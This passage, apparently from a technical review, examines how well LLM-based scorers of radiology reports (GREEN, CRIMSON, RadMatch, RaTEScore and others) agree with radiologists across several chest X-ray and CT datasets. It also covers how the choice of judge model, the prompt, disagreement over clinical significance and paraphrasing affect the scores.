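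The researchers conclude that GPT-4 Turbo is indistinguishable from an expert in counting total errors. But CheXprompt's prompt contains five examples with mean error counts, which show GPT-4 how strict the average rater is, and the radiologists had no such guide. A radiologist who is stricter than the others will always differ from their average, even when every error on the list is real.

The average ReXVal candidate has only 1.64 errors, so a difference of 0.71 between radiologists' counts is more than 40% of the average. A scorer can therefore agree with radiologists as closely as they agree with each other and still give a poor estimate of the number of errors in any one report.

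### What ReXVal leaves untested

ReXVal has only 50 reference reports, all from one Boston hospital. Each is paired with four candidate reports, so the 200 pairs contain less information than 200 unrelated pairs would. GREEN's training data included reports from the same hospital, and reporting habits differ between hospitals, so its result on ReXVal doesn't show how well it would do elsewhere.

The candidates are also unusual because Yu and colleagues picked each one for its high score on one of four older metrics. Reports that do badly on all four are therefore rare in ReXVal, and so are the faults peculiar to generators, such as repeating a sentence or contradicting an earlier one. Baharoon and colleagues found that BLEU and CheXbert each agreed best with the radiologists on the candidates picked using that metric, although those candidates would all have high scores, which might be expected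 to put the metric at a disadvantage.

A bigger problem is that longer candidates tend to contain more errors. Corbière and colleagues found a tau of 0.59 between a candidate's word count and its number of errors on ReXVal, which is higher than RaTEScore's tau and almost as high as the GREEN score's. The texts are impressions, and a very short impression usually states that nothing is wrong, which leaves little room for error. A scorer that simply finds more errors in longer texts will therefore agree well with radiologists on this dataset.

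Researchers have also used ReXVal to make design decisions. Ostmeier and colleagues chose among their student models partly by agreement with ReXVal's radiologists, and Wang and colleagues used it to compare prompts. CheXprompt's five examples probably come from it. These decisions favour whatever happens to work on ReXVal's 200 pairs. Ostmeier and colleagues warn that new scores may overfit to this type of test, and Bologna and colleagues note that other researchers have questioned ReXVal's reliability.

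Results on other data suggest the warning was justified. FineRadScore's tau fell from at least 0.70 on ReXVal to between 0.17 and 0.38 when Bologna and colleagues tested it on the findings sections that Xu and colleagues had collected. CRIMSON's tau on those sections was 0.20 to 0.26. Overfitting may not explain the whole drop, because the judge models were different and the reports were longer and contained more errors.

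### Reports written by generators

Those findings sections are from RadEvalExpert, the set of 208 chest X-ray studies with three candidates each. Unlike ReXVal's candidates, all 624 were written by report generators. Radiologists sorted the errors into the six ReXVal categories and a seventh for badly written text, and marked each error as significant or insignificant. They found an average of 3.94 significant errors per report, more than three times as many as in ReXVal.

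In Corbière and colleagues' comparison, RadMatch's count of significant errors reached a tau of 0.52 with the radiologists' count. The next best scorers, CRIMSON and RadFact, reached 0.23, and GREEN reached 0.18.

Most of this lead probably comes from comparing an error count with scores. When Bologna and colleagues had three judge models count errors with GREEN's prompt, the counts reached 0.51 to 0.56 on the findings sections, while the GREEN scores from the same answers reached only 0.29 to 0.33. These figures aren't directly comparable with RadMatch's 0.52 because they exclude the impressions and come from other judge models. But Gemma 4 31B, RadMatch's usual judge, also reached 0.56 on the full dataset when Corbière and colleagues simply asked it for the number of significant errors.

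Corbière and colleagues list no inter-expert agreement for RadEvalExpert, so a tau of 0.52 could mean that the scorers still make many mistakes on these reports, or that radiologists would also disagree with each other about them.

RadPref provides radiologists' ratings to compare the scores against. Baharoon and colleagues took 100 reference reports from ReXGradient-160K, a public collection of chest X-ray reports, and collected two candidate reports for each. Three cardiothoracic radiologists marked the errors in every candidate and rated it from 1 (completely wrong or dangerous) to 5 (clinically equivalent to the reference). The paper describes the candidates as a mix of reports generated by MedGemma, real reports about other patients, and references edited by a language model. According to Corbière and colleagues, however, every pair in the released data consists of one report written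 by MedGemma and one written by GPT.

| | Tau with significant errors | Tau with all errors |
|---|---|---|
| Another radiologist | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| RadMatch | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| RadFact | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| CRIMSON | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| GREEN score | 0.51 | 0.62 |

RadMatch leads on both measures but is still well below the radiologists. The gap is wider than on ReXVal, where the comparable figures for all errors were 0.79 and 0.81.

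The ratings allow a more practical test of whether a scorer ranks the same candidate higher as the radiologists do, and by a similar margin. For each reference, Baharoon and colleagues compared the difference between the two candidates' ratings with the difference between their scores. When Corbière and colleagues repeated this test, RadMatch and CRIMSON tied with a tau of 0.64. CRIMSON led by 0.82 to 0.76 on Pearson's correlation, which also accounts for the size of the differences. CRIMSON's fractional scores can reflect a small difference between candidates, whereas RadMatch's whole numbers were the same for both candidates in 26 of the 100 cases.

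### CT reports

Corbière and colleagues built MetricEval-BodyCT because nearly all existing datasets with individually marked errors covered chest X-rays. They collected 100 CT reports from several US centres, half covering the chest and half the abdomen and pelvis. Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote each report three times in a single style and added zero to seven errors to each version, so the three versions of each report are similar in length and wording and differ mainly in their errors.

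Four board-certified radiologists marked the errors. Two of them read each candidate report without knowing which errors Claude had added, and scorers are judged against the radiologists' marks rather than Claude's list. In 600 readings, the radiologists recorded 1,582 errors, of which 57% were false findings.

| | Tau with significant errors | Tau with all errors |
|---|---|---|
| The other radiologist | 0.40 | 0.69 |
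| RadMatch | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| CRIMSON | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| RadFact | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| GREEN score | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Counting words is useless here, with a tau of 0.02, so length can't explain any scorer's success.

On significant errors, RadMatch agrees with each radiologist slightly better than the two radiologists agree with each other. This does not necessarily make RadMatch the better judge, since a more consistent scorer can agree with each of two inconsistent ones more than they agree with each other. The radiologists also often disagreed about which errors were significant, so matching their level of agreement is a low bar. On all errors, the radiologists agreed with each other much better, and RadMatch's agreement with them was well below that level. Gemma 4 31B came closer, at 0.66, with a single call.

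Unlike RadEvalExpert, this dataset uses edited copies of the references as candidates, so every sentence that Claude left correct still matches a reference sentence in content and order. A report generated from the scan won't follow the radiologist's report so closely, so its findings will be harder to match.

GREEN did much better in another study of CT reports, *CTest-Metric* (Sharma, Bejar and colleagues, 2026), with a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with experts. Like Kendall's tau, Spearman's correlation compares rankings, but it usually gives higher values. Bologna and colleagues note that a Spearman correlation of about 0.7 can correspond to a tau of about 0.5.

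Even a tau of 0.5 would be far above 0.16. Part of the difference may be that the experts in *CTest-Metric* rated whole reports, and GREEN's score suits ratings better than error counts. MetricEval-BodyCT also removes differences in length and style that might help a scorer in other tests. GREEN was trained to mark errors mainly on chest X-ray reports, so a developer using it on CT reports should first check it against radiologists' marks on similar reports.

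### How much the judge model matters

The early scorers' agreement with radiologists depended heavily on the judge model. Using the same kind of prompt, Wang and colleagues got a tau of 0.73 on ReXVal with GPT-4 but only about 0.58 with GPT-3.5. CheXprompt also did much worse with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which counted too many errors. Since a constant overcount wouldn't lower tau, the number of extra errors must have varied between reports and changed their ranking.

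The choice of judge model matters less among recent models. Corbière and colleagues ran RadMatch with eight judge models, and six of them reached 0.79 to 0.82 on ReXVal, 0.51 to 0.53 on RadEvalExpert and 0.61 to 0.64 for significant errors on RadPref. The six include the commercial models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and the open models Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8-27B, which a hospital can run on its own computers. The newest commercial model had no clear advantage over the open ones.

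The exception was MedGemma 1.5, a medical model with 4 billion parameters. Its tau was 0.38 on RadEvalExpert and 0.17 for significant errors on MetricEval-BodyCT. On the latter, it found an average of 11 errors per report, compared with about 2 for Gemma 4 31B. MedGemma often failed to produce a valid list of matches. If the list is still invalid after two more attempts, RadMatch keeps the valid matches and treats every other finding as unmatched, so an abnormality that both reports mention can count twice, as an omission and as a false finding.

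A small judge model can work if its developers train it for the task, as they did with GREEN, which has 7 billion parameters. But the training may not carry over to other reports. Bologna and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on the RaTE-Eval ratings, and its tau on that dataset's test reports was 0.58, the highest of any judge they tried. On the findings sections of RadEvalExpert, the trained model's tau was only 0.19.

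Giving a model more time to reason doesn't reliably help. With GREEN's prompt on RaTE-Eval, Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with radiologists fell from 0.45 at low reasoning effort to 0.20 at high effort, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 0.43 to 0.21. Two of the GPT models improved slightly. Corbière and colleagues found that Gemma's thinking mode made RadMatch almost eight times slower on ReXVal without improving its agreement.

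### How much the prompt matters

Bologna and colleagues also proposed their own scorer, VERT. It uses GREEN's error categories but also has the judge model give an overall accuracy score, instead of calculating one from the error counts. They used half of each dataset to choose among four prompts and kept the other half for a final comparison.

In that comparison, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, VERT reached a tau of 0.36 on RadEvalExpert's findings sections and the GREEN score reached 0.32. On RaTE-Eval, VERT reached 0.49 and GREEN 0.41. Asking the judge to apply a weighted formula reduced agreement. With GPT-4.1 mini, tau fell to 0.08 on the half of the findings sections used to choose a prompt.

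These results favour simple prompts, and scorers with more elaborate instructions did worse in the same study. On RaTE-Eval, across three judge models, VERT reached 0.43 to 0.45, CRIMSON 0.22 to 0.30 and FineRadScore 0.14 to 0.21. But CRIMSON and FineRadScore were designed for chest X-rays, and RaTE-Eval covers many other kinds of scan. On RadEvalExpert's chest X-ray reports, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, FineRadScore reached 0.38 and VERT 0.34. VERT also did far worse on those reports than the error count from GREEN's prompt.

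Adding examples to the prompt can raise agreement further. With ten examples and descriptions of the error types, VERT's agreement with radiologists rose from 0.36 to 0.45 on the findings sections. But the examples came from the same dataset as the test reports, because that dataset has no separate training portion. On RaTE-Eval, the same prompt raised agreement only from 0.445 to 0.453.

A scorer with a higher tau doesn't necessarily count errors more accurately. Most of the judge models that Bologna and colleagues tested overcounted errors in reports where radiologists had found fewer than six, and undercounted them in reports with more than six. This narrows the range of counts but keeps most reports in the right order, so it barely lowers tau.

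Random variation between runs also has little effect on tau. Over five runs, RadMatch's agreement with radiologists changed by at most 0.017 on the three datasets where Corbière and colleagues tested it. Scores for single reports can vary much more. In the same test, the CRIMSON score of one ReXVal candidate changed by 1.00 between runs, half the length of its scale. GREEN avoids this variation because its model always picks the most likely next word.

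### Choosing between two good generators

Developers mostly use scorers to decide which of two generators is better, and a high tau on these datasets doesn't show that a scorer can do that. Most of the report pairs used to compute tau are easy to order. Suppose that one report is much worse than the other in 80% of pairs, and that the remaining 20% are close. A scorer that gets every easy pair right and guesses on the close ones will order 90% of the pairs correctly and 10% wrongly, for a tau of 0.80. That is as good as any scorer's result on ReXVal, but this scorer couldn't tell which of two similar reports is better.

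Many of the pairs also involve different patients, whereas a developer compares two generators on the same X-rays. When Corbière and colleagues compared only candidate reports for the same RadEvalExpert study, RadMatch's lead over CRIMSON shrank from 0.27 to 0.10.

Testing on thousands of X-rays reduces the effect of random mistakes, but not of regular ones. Bologna and colleagues added errors to reports and found that judge models caught most false findings but undercounted omissions when a report had more than one. Suppose a scorer catches 95% of false findings and 75% of omissions, and two invented generators make these errors:

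| | False findings per report | Omissions per report | True total | Scorer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.98 |
| Generator B | 1.6 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 2.05 |

Generator B makes fewer errors, but the scorer ranks generator A higher, and a larger test set would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Differences between real generators can be this small. On MIMIC-CXR, RadMatch found 2.08 significant errors per report for CheXagent-2 and 2.28 for MAIRA-2. That gap is larger than the variation between RadMatch's runs, which Corbière and colleagues put at about 0.06. But comparing the gap with the variation between runs doesn't show whether RadMatch misses more of one generator's typical errors than of the other's.

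Ostmeier and colleagues tested agreement directly by having two radiologists choose the better of two generated reports on the same X-ray. They used 100 pairs, though both reports in each pair came from a single image-captioning model, and dropped the pairs on which the radiologists disagreed. The report the radiologists chose had the better GREEN score in 62% of the remaining pairs and the lower GREEN error count in 57%. The interval for the 62% figure runs from 49% to 75%, so the test doesn't rule out that the score did no better than chance.

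RadEvalExpert has reports from three generators on the same studies, so it could be used to test whether each scorer ranks the generators in the same order as radiologists do. That test would be closer to what developers need, but Corbière and colleagues instead give correlations over individual reports. Even a matching order would be weak evidence, since a scorer that guessed would get it right one time in six.

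## Deciding which errors are clinically significant

A judge model can find an error just by detecting a difference between the candidate report and the reference. Deciding whether the error is significant also requires predicting what the difference would have changed for the patient, and the two reports often don't contain enough information for that.

If a report leaves out calcium deposits in the aorta, the error is equally easy to find whatever the patient's age, but it matters far more at 25 than at 75. Leaving out "no pulmonary embolism" matters most when the doctor ordered the scan to look for a clot.

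GREEN's prompt, which Bologna and colleagues reprint, contains neither this patient information nor a definition of "clinically significant", so the judge model has to supply its own definition.

### How far radiologists agree

On MetricEval-BodyCT, the radiologists agreed much better on total errors (tau 0.69) than on clinically significant ones (0.40). Small counts may explain some of this gap. The average report had less than one significant error, so a single disputed error can easily change the order of two reports.

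But the radiologists also disagreed with the intended significance of the errors. Corbière and colleagues had Claude add only errors meant to be clinically significant, 1,072 in total. Two radiologists read each report, so full agreement with that intent would have produced 2,144 records of significant errors. The radiologists marked 460 as significant, which is 29% of all the errors they recorded.

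The radiologists considered 71% of the false findings insignificant, often because the added abnormality was benign. The figure was 83% in the reports with the fewest added errors and 65% in those with the most. The findings Claude added may have been more serious when it had to add many, or the radiologists may have judged errors more strictly in reports that were already bad.

ReXVal has a similar problem. In *ReEvalMed*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated how closely the counts of ReXVal's six radiologists correlated in each error category. For significant errors, the average correlation between two radiologists ranged from 0.12 to 0.55. For insignificant errors, it never exceeded 0.32 and was sometimes slightly negative, but these figures are unstable because such errors are rare in ReXVal. Li and colleagues also point out that the dataset doesn't include the radiologists' reasons,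 so developers can't learn from it why an error was significant in one report and not in another.

Radiologists still disagree about clinical significance when they are given written definitions. In *TransXplainRRG* (2026), two radiologists used the same definitions to sort 55 generated reports by risk. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.30. Their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.45.

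Agreement was even lower on RADPEER, the peer-review scheme behind ReXVal's division into significant and insignificant errors. Health Imaging describes a test in which 21 radiologists scored 25 known discrepancies. Kappa was 0.11 on the full scale and 0.20 after the researchers reduced it to two levels. However, RADPEER's main score grades how excusable a miss was, which isn't quite the same as how clinically significant it was.

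*A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) includes an example of a report that three radiologists judged differently. One found an insignificant error, one found a significant omission, and one would have changed nothing. When the researchers used a consensus approach, the share of reports with a critical error fell from 3.0% to 1.2% for human-written reports and from 4.6% to 3.1% for generated ones, so radiologists evidently disagreed about whether many of the errors were critical.

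### How well scorers grade severity

To test FineRadScore's severity labels, Huang and colleagues compared the highest severity it assigned in each report with the radiologist's highest. The average difference was 0.84 of a level on ReFiSco-v1 and 0.62 on ReFiSco-v0. On the scale of 0 to 4, only one level separates "not actionable" from "actionable nonurgent error". The test also covers only the worst line of each report, so the result would not change if FineRadScore underrated every lesser error.

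FineRadScore seemed to agree with one radiologist more closely than a second radiologist did. Huang and colleagues warn that this comparison may be unfair, because FineRadScore had the first radiologist's corrected report and the second radiologist didn't.

CRIMSON gave an error the same severity label as a radiologist in 75% to 82% of cases, depending on the radiologist. Most disagreements were between neighbouring levels. These figures cover only errors that CRIMSON and the radiologist both found and put in the same category, which are probably the clearer ones.

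Weighting errors by severity raised the tau between CRIMSON's error count and the radiologists' in all four ReXVal groups. Pearson's correlation rose less, by at most 0.05, and not at all in one group. Baharoon and colleagues take the higher tau as evidence that the weights bring CRIMSON closer to expert judgement. But the radiologists' count gave every significant error the same weight, so a missed tension pneumothorax and a missed nodule each added one. The weights probably help because they make trivial errors count for less or nothing. The test can't show whether an urgent error should count twice as much as an actionable one.

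RadMatch tends to overrate errors. Radiologists who reviewed its decisions kept only 75 of its 100 "significant" labels, including 43 of 61 on abdominal CT and 32 of 39 on chest CT and chest X-rays. In MetricEval-BodyCT, radiologists also rated a smaller share of errors significant in abdominal reports (24%) than in chest reports (35%). RadMatch may therefore overrate the minor findings that are common in abdominal scans.

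### RadJudge

Baharoon and colleagues built a separate test, RadJudge, from 30 cases in ten categories. Each case has several candidate reports, which three cardiothoracic radiologists reviewed independently. A case has a correct answer only if the radiologists agreed on one. A scorer passes if it ranks the candidates in the same order as the radiologists, or if its scores differ by no more than 0.01 when the radiologists consider the candidates equivalent.

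Two of the categories directly concern clinical significance. In one, an error's importance depends on the patient's age or the indication. In the other, the errors in the candidate reports differ in importance.

| Scorer | Patient context (of 3) | Clinical significance (of 3) | All cases (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 3 | 3 | 30 |
| GREEN | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| RaTEScore | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| CheXbert | 0 | 2 | 8 |
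| RadCliQ | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| BERTScore | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| RadGraph | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| BLEU | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| ROUGE-L | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The context results are unsurprising, because CRIMSON is the only scorer in the table that takes the patient's age and indication as input. The significance cases are also hard for GREEN, because its formula counts every significant error equally. But RaTEScore, CheXbert and RadCliQ passed two of the three significance cases without measuring severity, so three cases are too few to distinguish good judgement from luck.

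CRIMSON's perfect total on RadJudge is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same team wrote both and several of the test's categories match CRIMSON's own rules, such as ignoring normal findings. RadJudge also excludes cases on which the radiologists disagreed, so it can show that a scorer gets clear cases right, but not how it handles the many decisions about significance that are unclear.

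### Detecting significant errors and tolerating harmless differences

A scorer could detect every significant error by calling every difference significant. Li and colleagues therefore designed ReEvalMed to test whether scorers also ignore harmless differences. They paired real reports with rewritten versions that contained either a significant error or a harmless difference. For example, changing the size of a mass from 3 cm to 8 cm is a significant error, while changing the reported position of a breathing tube from within 1 cm of the windpipe's fork to within 0.9 cm is harmless.

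*Beyond Scalar Scores*, published in June 2026, applied this test to a wide range of scorers, using 200 pairs of each kind. In the table, detection is the share of significant errors that the scorer labelled significant, and tolerance is the share of harmless differences that it labelled harmless. The last three rows are general-purpose models prompted to list and grade the errors in one call.

| Scorer or model | Detection | Tolerance |
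|---|---|---|
| RaTEScore | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| GREEN | 53.5% | 41.5% |
| RadFact | 80% | 56% |
| FineRadScore | 86.5% | 68.5% |
| CRIMSON | 75% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% | 84% |

Random guessing would give about 50% on both measures. GREEN does no better on average, and RaTEScore does worse, so harmless differences tended to lower RaTEScore more than significant errors did. This makes sense for a scorer that compares terms, because changing "left" to "right" alters one word, while a harmless rewrite can alter a whole sentence.

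The scorers in the first five rows produce a number, so each needed a cut-off between "significant" and "harmless". The researchers chose the most balanced cut-off for each scorer using the same 400 pairs they tested it on, which gave these scorers an advantage. A developer with new reports would have to choose the cut-off in advance and would probably get worse results.

Under the published rule, a pair counts as harmless only if the prompted model lists at least one insignificant error and no serious ones. The rule doesn't classify pairs in which the model finds no errors, although that would be a reasonable answer for a harmless rewrite. If the researchers counted such answers as failures, the prompted models are more tolerant of harmless rewrites than the table suggests.

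Even so, most of the models seem too strict. Seven of the eight detected more than 90% of the significant errors, but only Claude Sonnet 4.5 tolerated more than two-thirds of the harmless differences. Asking for the differences and their severity in separate calls didn't reliably help. It raised GPT-5.1's tolerance from 42.5% to 69.5% but lowered Claude's from 84% to 51%.

Accuracy also depends on how difficult the reports are. RadFact and FineRadScore correctly classified all 50 pairs from Open-i, a collection with shorter and simpler reports.

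The researchers addressed this by training small models to distinguish clinically significant errors from harmless differences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote each of 2,000 chest X-ray reports twice, once with a significant error and once with a harmless difference. Qwen3-8B and MedGemma-4B were trained first to reproduce the labels, then to prefer the correct severity label to its opposite. In the one-call setting, MedGemma's detection rose from 49% to 75.5% and its tolerance from 9% to 80%.

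That is a large improvement for a model with 4 billion parameters, but it only brings MedGemma level with CRIMSON. The best trained version averaged 78.5% across the two measures and CRIMSON averaged 77.8%, a difference that isn't statistically significant. The trained models are more balanced than medical models with 32 billion parameters, but one of those, LingShu-32B, has a higher average of 81.8%, so the statement in *Beyond Scalar Scores* that the trained models surpass them doesn't hold for average score.

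A clinician checked 400 of the synthetic pairs and flagged 28. In one, Claude had changed a normal report to say that poor image quality made it impossible to rule out free air, and added a recommendation to repeat the X-ray. Claude labeled the error "significant", but the clinician disagreed because the patient would only need another X-ray. Claude's label might have been right under the definition in MetricEval-BodyCT, which includes any error that would change follow-up.

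### Is it enough to agree as well as radiologists do?

RadMatch's count of significant errors reached a tau of 0.45 with the radiologists on MetricEval-BodyCT, slightly above the 0.40 between radiologists. Arguably, a scorer shouldn't be expected to do better than an expert.

But on this dataset, a scorer can reach 0.40 without judging significance well. The single call to Gemma 4 31B that Corbière and colleagues tested reached 0.42, although its counts followed the insignificant errors just as closely. RadMatch's count of all errors, which ignores significance, reached 0.38. On RadEvalExpert, that count agreed with the radiologists' significant errors slightly better (0.57) than the count designed for significant errors did (0.52), though the difference could be due to chance.

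A scorer could achieve a correlation above 0.40. Suppose each report has a correct number of significant errors, and each radiologist's count equals that number plus some random error. If the two radiologists' counts have a correlation of 0.40, a perfect scorer would have a correlation of about 0.63 (the square root of 0.40) with each of them. This calculation applies to Pearson's correlation and only loosely to tau, but it suggests that a scorer at 0.45 could still improve considerably.

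The calculation also assumes that a correct count exists. If one radiologist counts every finding that needs a follow-up scan and another counts only those that need treatment, their disagreement isn't random, and averaging their counts produces a standard that neither uses.

A written guideline is the best solution to this problem. CRIMSON and RadMatch both have one, which gives each judge model a single standard for all reports and lets developers who use the same version compare their results. Corbière and colleagues note that if a radiologist objects to a decision, the correction can be traced to the rule or example that needs to change.

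A scorer can consistently apply a wrong guideline, however. CRIMSON and RadMatch have opposite rules for a 7 mm lung nodule reported as 5 mm, and each could apply its rule every time. If a scorer always treats harmless extra findings as more serious than they are, a generator that mentions many of them will look more dangerous than it is, and testing more reports won't correct this.

Testing the guideline itself would take a different kind of experiment. Researchers could give some doctors the reference report and others the report with the error, provide both groups with the patient's history, and see whether their treatment choices differ.

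## How scores change when only the wording changes

Radiologists may write either "cardiomegaly" or "enlarged cardiac silhouette" to mean that the heart looks too big. A scorer that treats these as different findings will grade a generated report wrongly, even if it has a perfect guideline for which errors are clinically significant.

To test whether a scorer is sensitive to wording alone, researchers change a report's wording, order or format but keep its clinical content. The score should barely change. But a program that gave every report 0.5 would also pass, so researchers also need to make a small edit that reverses the meaning, such as deleting "no" from "no pneumothorax", and check that the score drops sharply.

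It isn't always obvious whether a change belongs in a test of wording or a test of meaning. Fu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *AgentsEval*, count replacing "tiny lesion" with "small lesion" as a mild change of meaning. Under CRIMSON's rules, that difference is negligible.

### Corrections to reports that needed none

Huang and colleagues gave FineRadScore pairs of reports with the same content, so the right number of corrections was always zero. The table shows how many corrections FineRadScore made per report.

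| How the two reports differed | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 0 |
| Order of the sentences | 0.03 | 0.315 |
| Wording | 0.75 | 3.5 |

GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases, and radiologists checked that the meaning hadn't changed. FineRadScore's prompt includes an instruction to ignore differences in style, but both judge models still made corrections because of them. GPT-4 may have had an advantage in this test because the paraphrases were in its own style.

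The judge models labelled most of these corrections "not actionable", but each correction still adds at least 1 to the sum of severity numbers. With Claude 3 Opus as the judge, a perfect paraphrase would therefore get an average sum of at least 3.5, close to the 4 for a missed tension pneumothorax. The maximum severity number is less affected, because any number of "not actionable" corrections raises it only to 1.

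In another experiment, the paraphrased candidates also contained real errors. Of the lines that the radiologist had left unchanged, GPT-4 also left 72% unchanged and Claude 3 Opus left 51%, compared with 95% and 91% with the original wording. Shuffling the reference lowered these figures less, to 93% and 80%.

The models still caught most of the real errors in the paraphrased reports. GPT-4 rewrote 87% of the lines that the radiologist had rewritten, and Claude 3 Opus rewrote 94%. Changing the wording mainly causes false alarms, which make good reports look worse than they are.

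### Synonyms against opposites

Zhao and colleagues combined the two tests. They had Mixtral 8x7B, an open language model, rewrite 847 reports twice, once with synonyms and once with the opposite meaning. A metric passed if it scored the synonym version higher.

RaTEScore passed in 67.0% of cases and CheXbert in 66.6%. Guessing would give 50%, and several older metrics did far worse than that, including BERTScore (14.0%) and BLEU (11.9%). These metrics reward shared words, and reversing the meaning of a sentence usually changes fewer words than paraphrasing it.

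One of the originals reads "The appendix is well visualized and air-filled." In the synonym version, the appendix "is seen and contains gas", and in the opposite version it is "poorly visualized and not air-filled". The opposite version keeps nearly all the original words, so RaTEScore can distinguish the versions only if its tagger gives the reversed terms a different type, which triggers the penalty.

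The table shows what happens if the tagger makes mistakes. It assumes three equally weighted terms and a penalty of 0.37. It uses invented cosines of 1 for "appendix", 0.6 and 0.7 for the two synonyms, and 0.9 for each of the two opposites.

| Version | What the tagger does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | Gives both terms the right type | 0.77 |
| Synonyms | Gives "contains gas" the wrong type | 0.62 |
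| Opposite | Notices both reversals | 0.56 |
| Opposite | Notices one reversal | 0.74 |
| Opposite | Notices neither | 0.93 |

If the tagger misses both reversals, the opposite version scores much higher. If it misses only one, the opposite version still scores higher when the tagger also mislabels a synonym. Such mistakes must be common, given the tagger's low precision in Zhao and colleagues' test.

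Some of the failures may be due to flawed rewrites by Mixtral. Zhao and colleagues don't describe checking the rewrites, and it is hard to say what the opposite of a report with ten findings would be. The test is also lenient in one way, because a version that wins by 0.001 counts as much as one that wins by 0.5.

Li and colleagues published average scores for their own rewrites, after clinicians had checked every pair. RaTEScore averaged 92 out of 100 when the rewrite reversed a negative statement, for example by changing "No evidence of pneumothorax" to "Pneumothorax is present", and 65 when it made a harmless change to the wording of a negative statement. GREEN averaged 81 for the reversals and 83 for the harmless changes.

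These averages make both scorers look worse than they are. Li and colleagues often cut the harmless pairs down to the changed sentence, so that shared text wouldn't inflate the scores, but kept much of the surrounding report in the pairs with a significant error. GREEN gives 0.90 to a report with nine matched findings and one real error, but 0 to a pair with a single finding if it wrongly counts the rewording as a significant error. This difference in length probably also contributed to the poor results of GREEN and RaTEScore in *Beyond Scalar Scores*, which used one cut-off per scorer for both long and short pairs.

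A smaller experiment by the same team avoids the problem by using the same four reports throughout. One set of rewrites had only harmless changes, such as replacing "mild cardiomegaly" with "mild enlargement of the cardiac silhouette". In another set, each report had one significant error, such as an abnormality placed in the wrong lobes of the lungs. Every scorer the team tested, including GREEN, gave the reports with a significant error a higher average score than the harmless rewrites. Li and colleagues suggest this happened because the harmless rewrites changed more of the text.

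### GREEN and CRIMSON

GREEN did better in a test on chest CT reports by Sharma and colleagues. They used a language model to rephrase reports from seven generators and compared the average scores before and after. GREEN was one of the two steadiest of the eight metrics. RadGraph was the least steady of the clinical ones, and its average score changed by between -42% and +69%, depending on the generator.

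They also added errors to the reference reports, mostly wrong sides and reversed negations, and scored the results against the originals.

| Errors added | Fall in GREEN | Fall in RadGraph |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Two | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Several | 0.61 | 0.40 |

A fall of 0.08 is about what GREEN's formula would give if one of twelve matched findings became a significant error. GREEN therefore seems to detect most single errors in these reports, although each error lowers the score only slightly because the reports contain many correct findings. BERTScore fell by only 0.02 even when the reports contained several errors.

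CRG, the other steady metric, compares only which abnormalities are present in each report, so rephrasing hardly affects its scores. Steadiness alone isn't enough, though, because those scores correlated negatively with experts' ratings.

GREEN's steadiness is also less certain than it looks. Sharma and colleagues compared average scores, so any increases for some reports and decreases for others after rephrasing would cancel out. They acknowledge that nobody independently checked the rewrites or the added errors.

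RadJudge, the test that Baharoon and colleagues built alongside CRIMSON, has three paraphrase cases. CRIMSON passed all three, GREEN passed one, and RaTEScore passed none. To pass, a scorer must give equivalent candidates scores within 0.01 of each other. RaTEScore can hardly do this, because in a short report a synonym with a cosine similarity of 0.95 already lowers the score by more than 0.01. The limit suits GREEN and CRIMSON better because they can give two differently worded reports exactly the same score.

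Three cases are too few to estimate reliably how often CRIMSON would fail on other reports. Baharoon and colleagues averaged its ReXVal results over five runs because the judge model's answers vary, so CRIMSON could sometimes miss the 0.01 limit even when the wording stays the same.

### How far can the wording change?

Fu and colleagues made three paraphrases of each report, from light to strong, and three versions with altered meaning, from mild to severe. Their scorer, AgentsEval, calls a language model several times to choose the clinical points that matter, find what each report says about them, and give each point 1, 0.5 or 0. The table shows average scores out of 100 for the findings sections of chest CT reports.

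| Version | BLEU | AgentsEval |
|---|---|---|
| Light paraphrase | 23.8 | 97.0 |
| Strong paraphrase | 8.0 | 96.5 |
| Mild change of meaning | 83.3 | 76.6 |
| Severe change of meaning | 39.7 | 10.6 |

BLEU scores a report with about 90% of its statements wrong higher than a light paraphrase. AgentsEval ranks the versions correctly, and its scores barely change when the paraphrasing is stronger.

AgentsEval gave paraphrased impressions a score of only about 80, whether the paraphrasing was light or strong. If the wording had caused the loss, the stronger paraphrases should have scored lower, so the cause may be something else in the procedure, such as how it chooses the clinical points. Scoring an exact copy of each impression would have tested this, but Fu and colleagues don't report such a score.

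AgentsEval's use of several model calls may not be what makes it robust. In the one example that Fu and colleagues print in full, a short prompt asking a single model to rate similarity gave the paraphrase 0.95 and the altered version 0.65, while AgentsEval gave them 0.94 and 0.55. The size of the judge model made a clearer difference. With a 32-billion-parameter model, AgentsEval separated paraphrases from altered reports almost as well as with a model twenty times larger. With 4 billion parameters the scores overlapped, and with 0.6 billion they didn't separate the two at all.

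### Reports from six hospitals

Paraphrases by a language model may not vary in the same ways as reports from different hospitals. *ReXamine-Global* (Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues, 2024) started with 240 real chest X-ray reports, 40 from each of six hospitals in the United States, Saudi Arabia, Taiwan, Australia, Germany and Lebanon. The Taiwanese reports were full of abbreviations such as "r/o" for "rule out", and the German ones had odd phrases from machine translation.

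GPT-4 rewrote each report in the style of MIMIC-CXR and then added a few errors to make a candidate report. The researchers scored each candidate once against the original report and once against the rewritten one without the errors. Both of these reports had the same content, so the two scores should have been equal.

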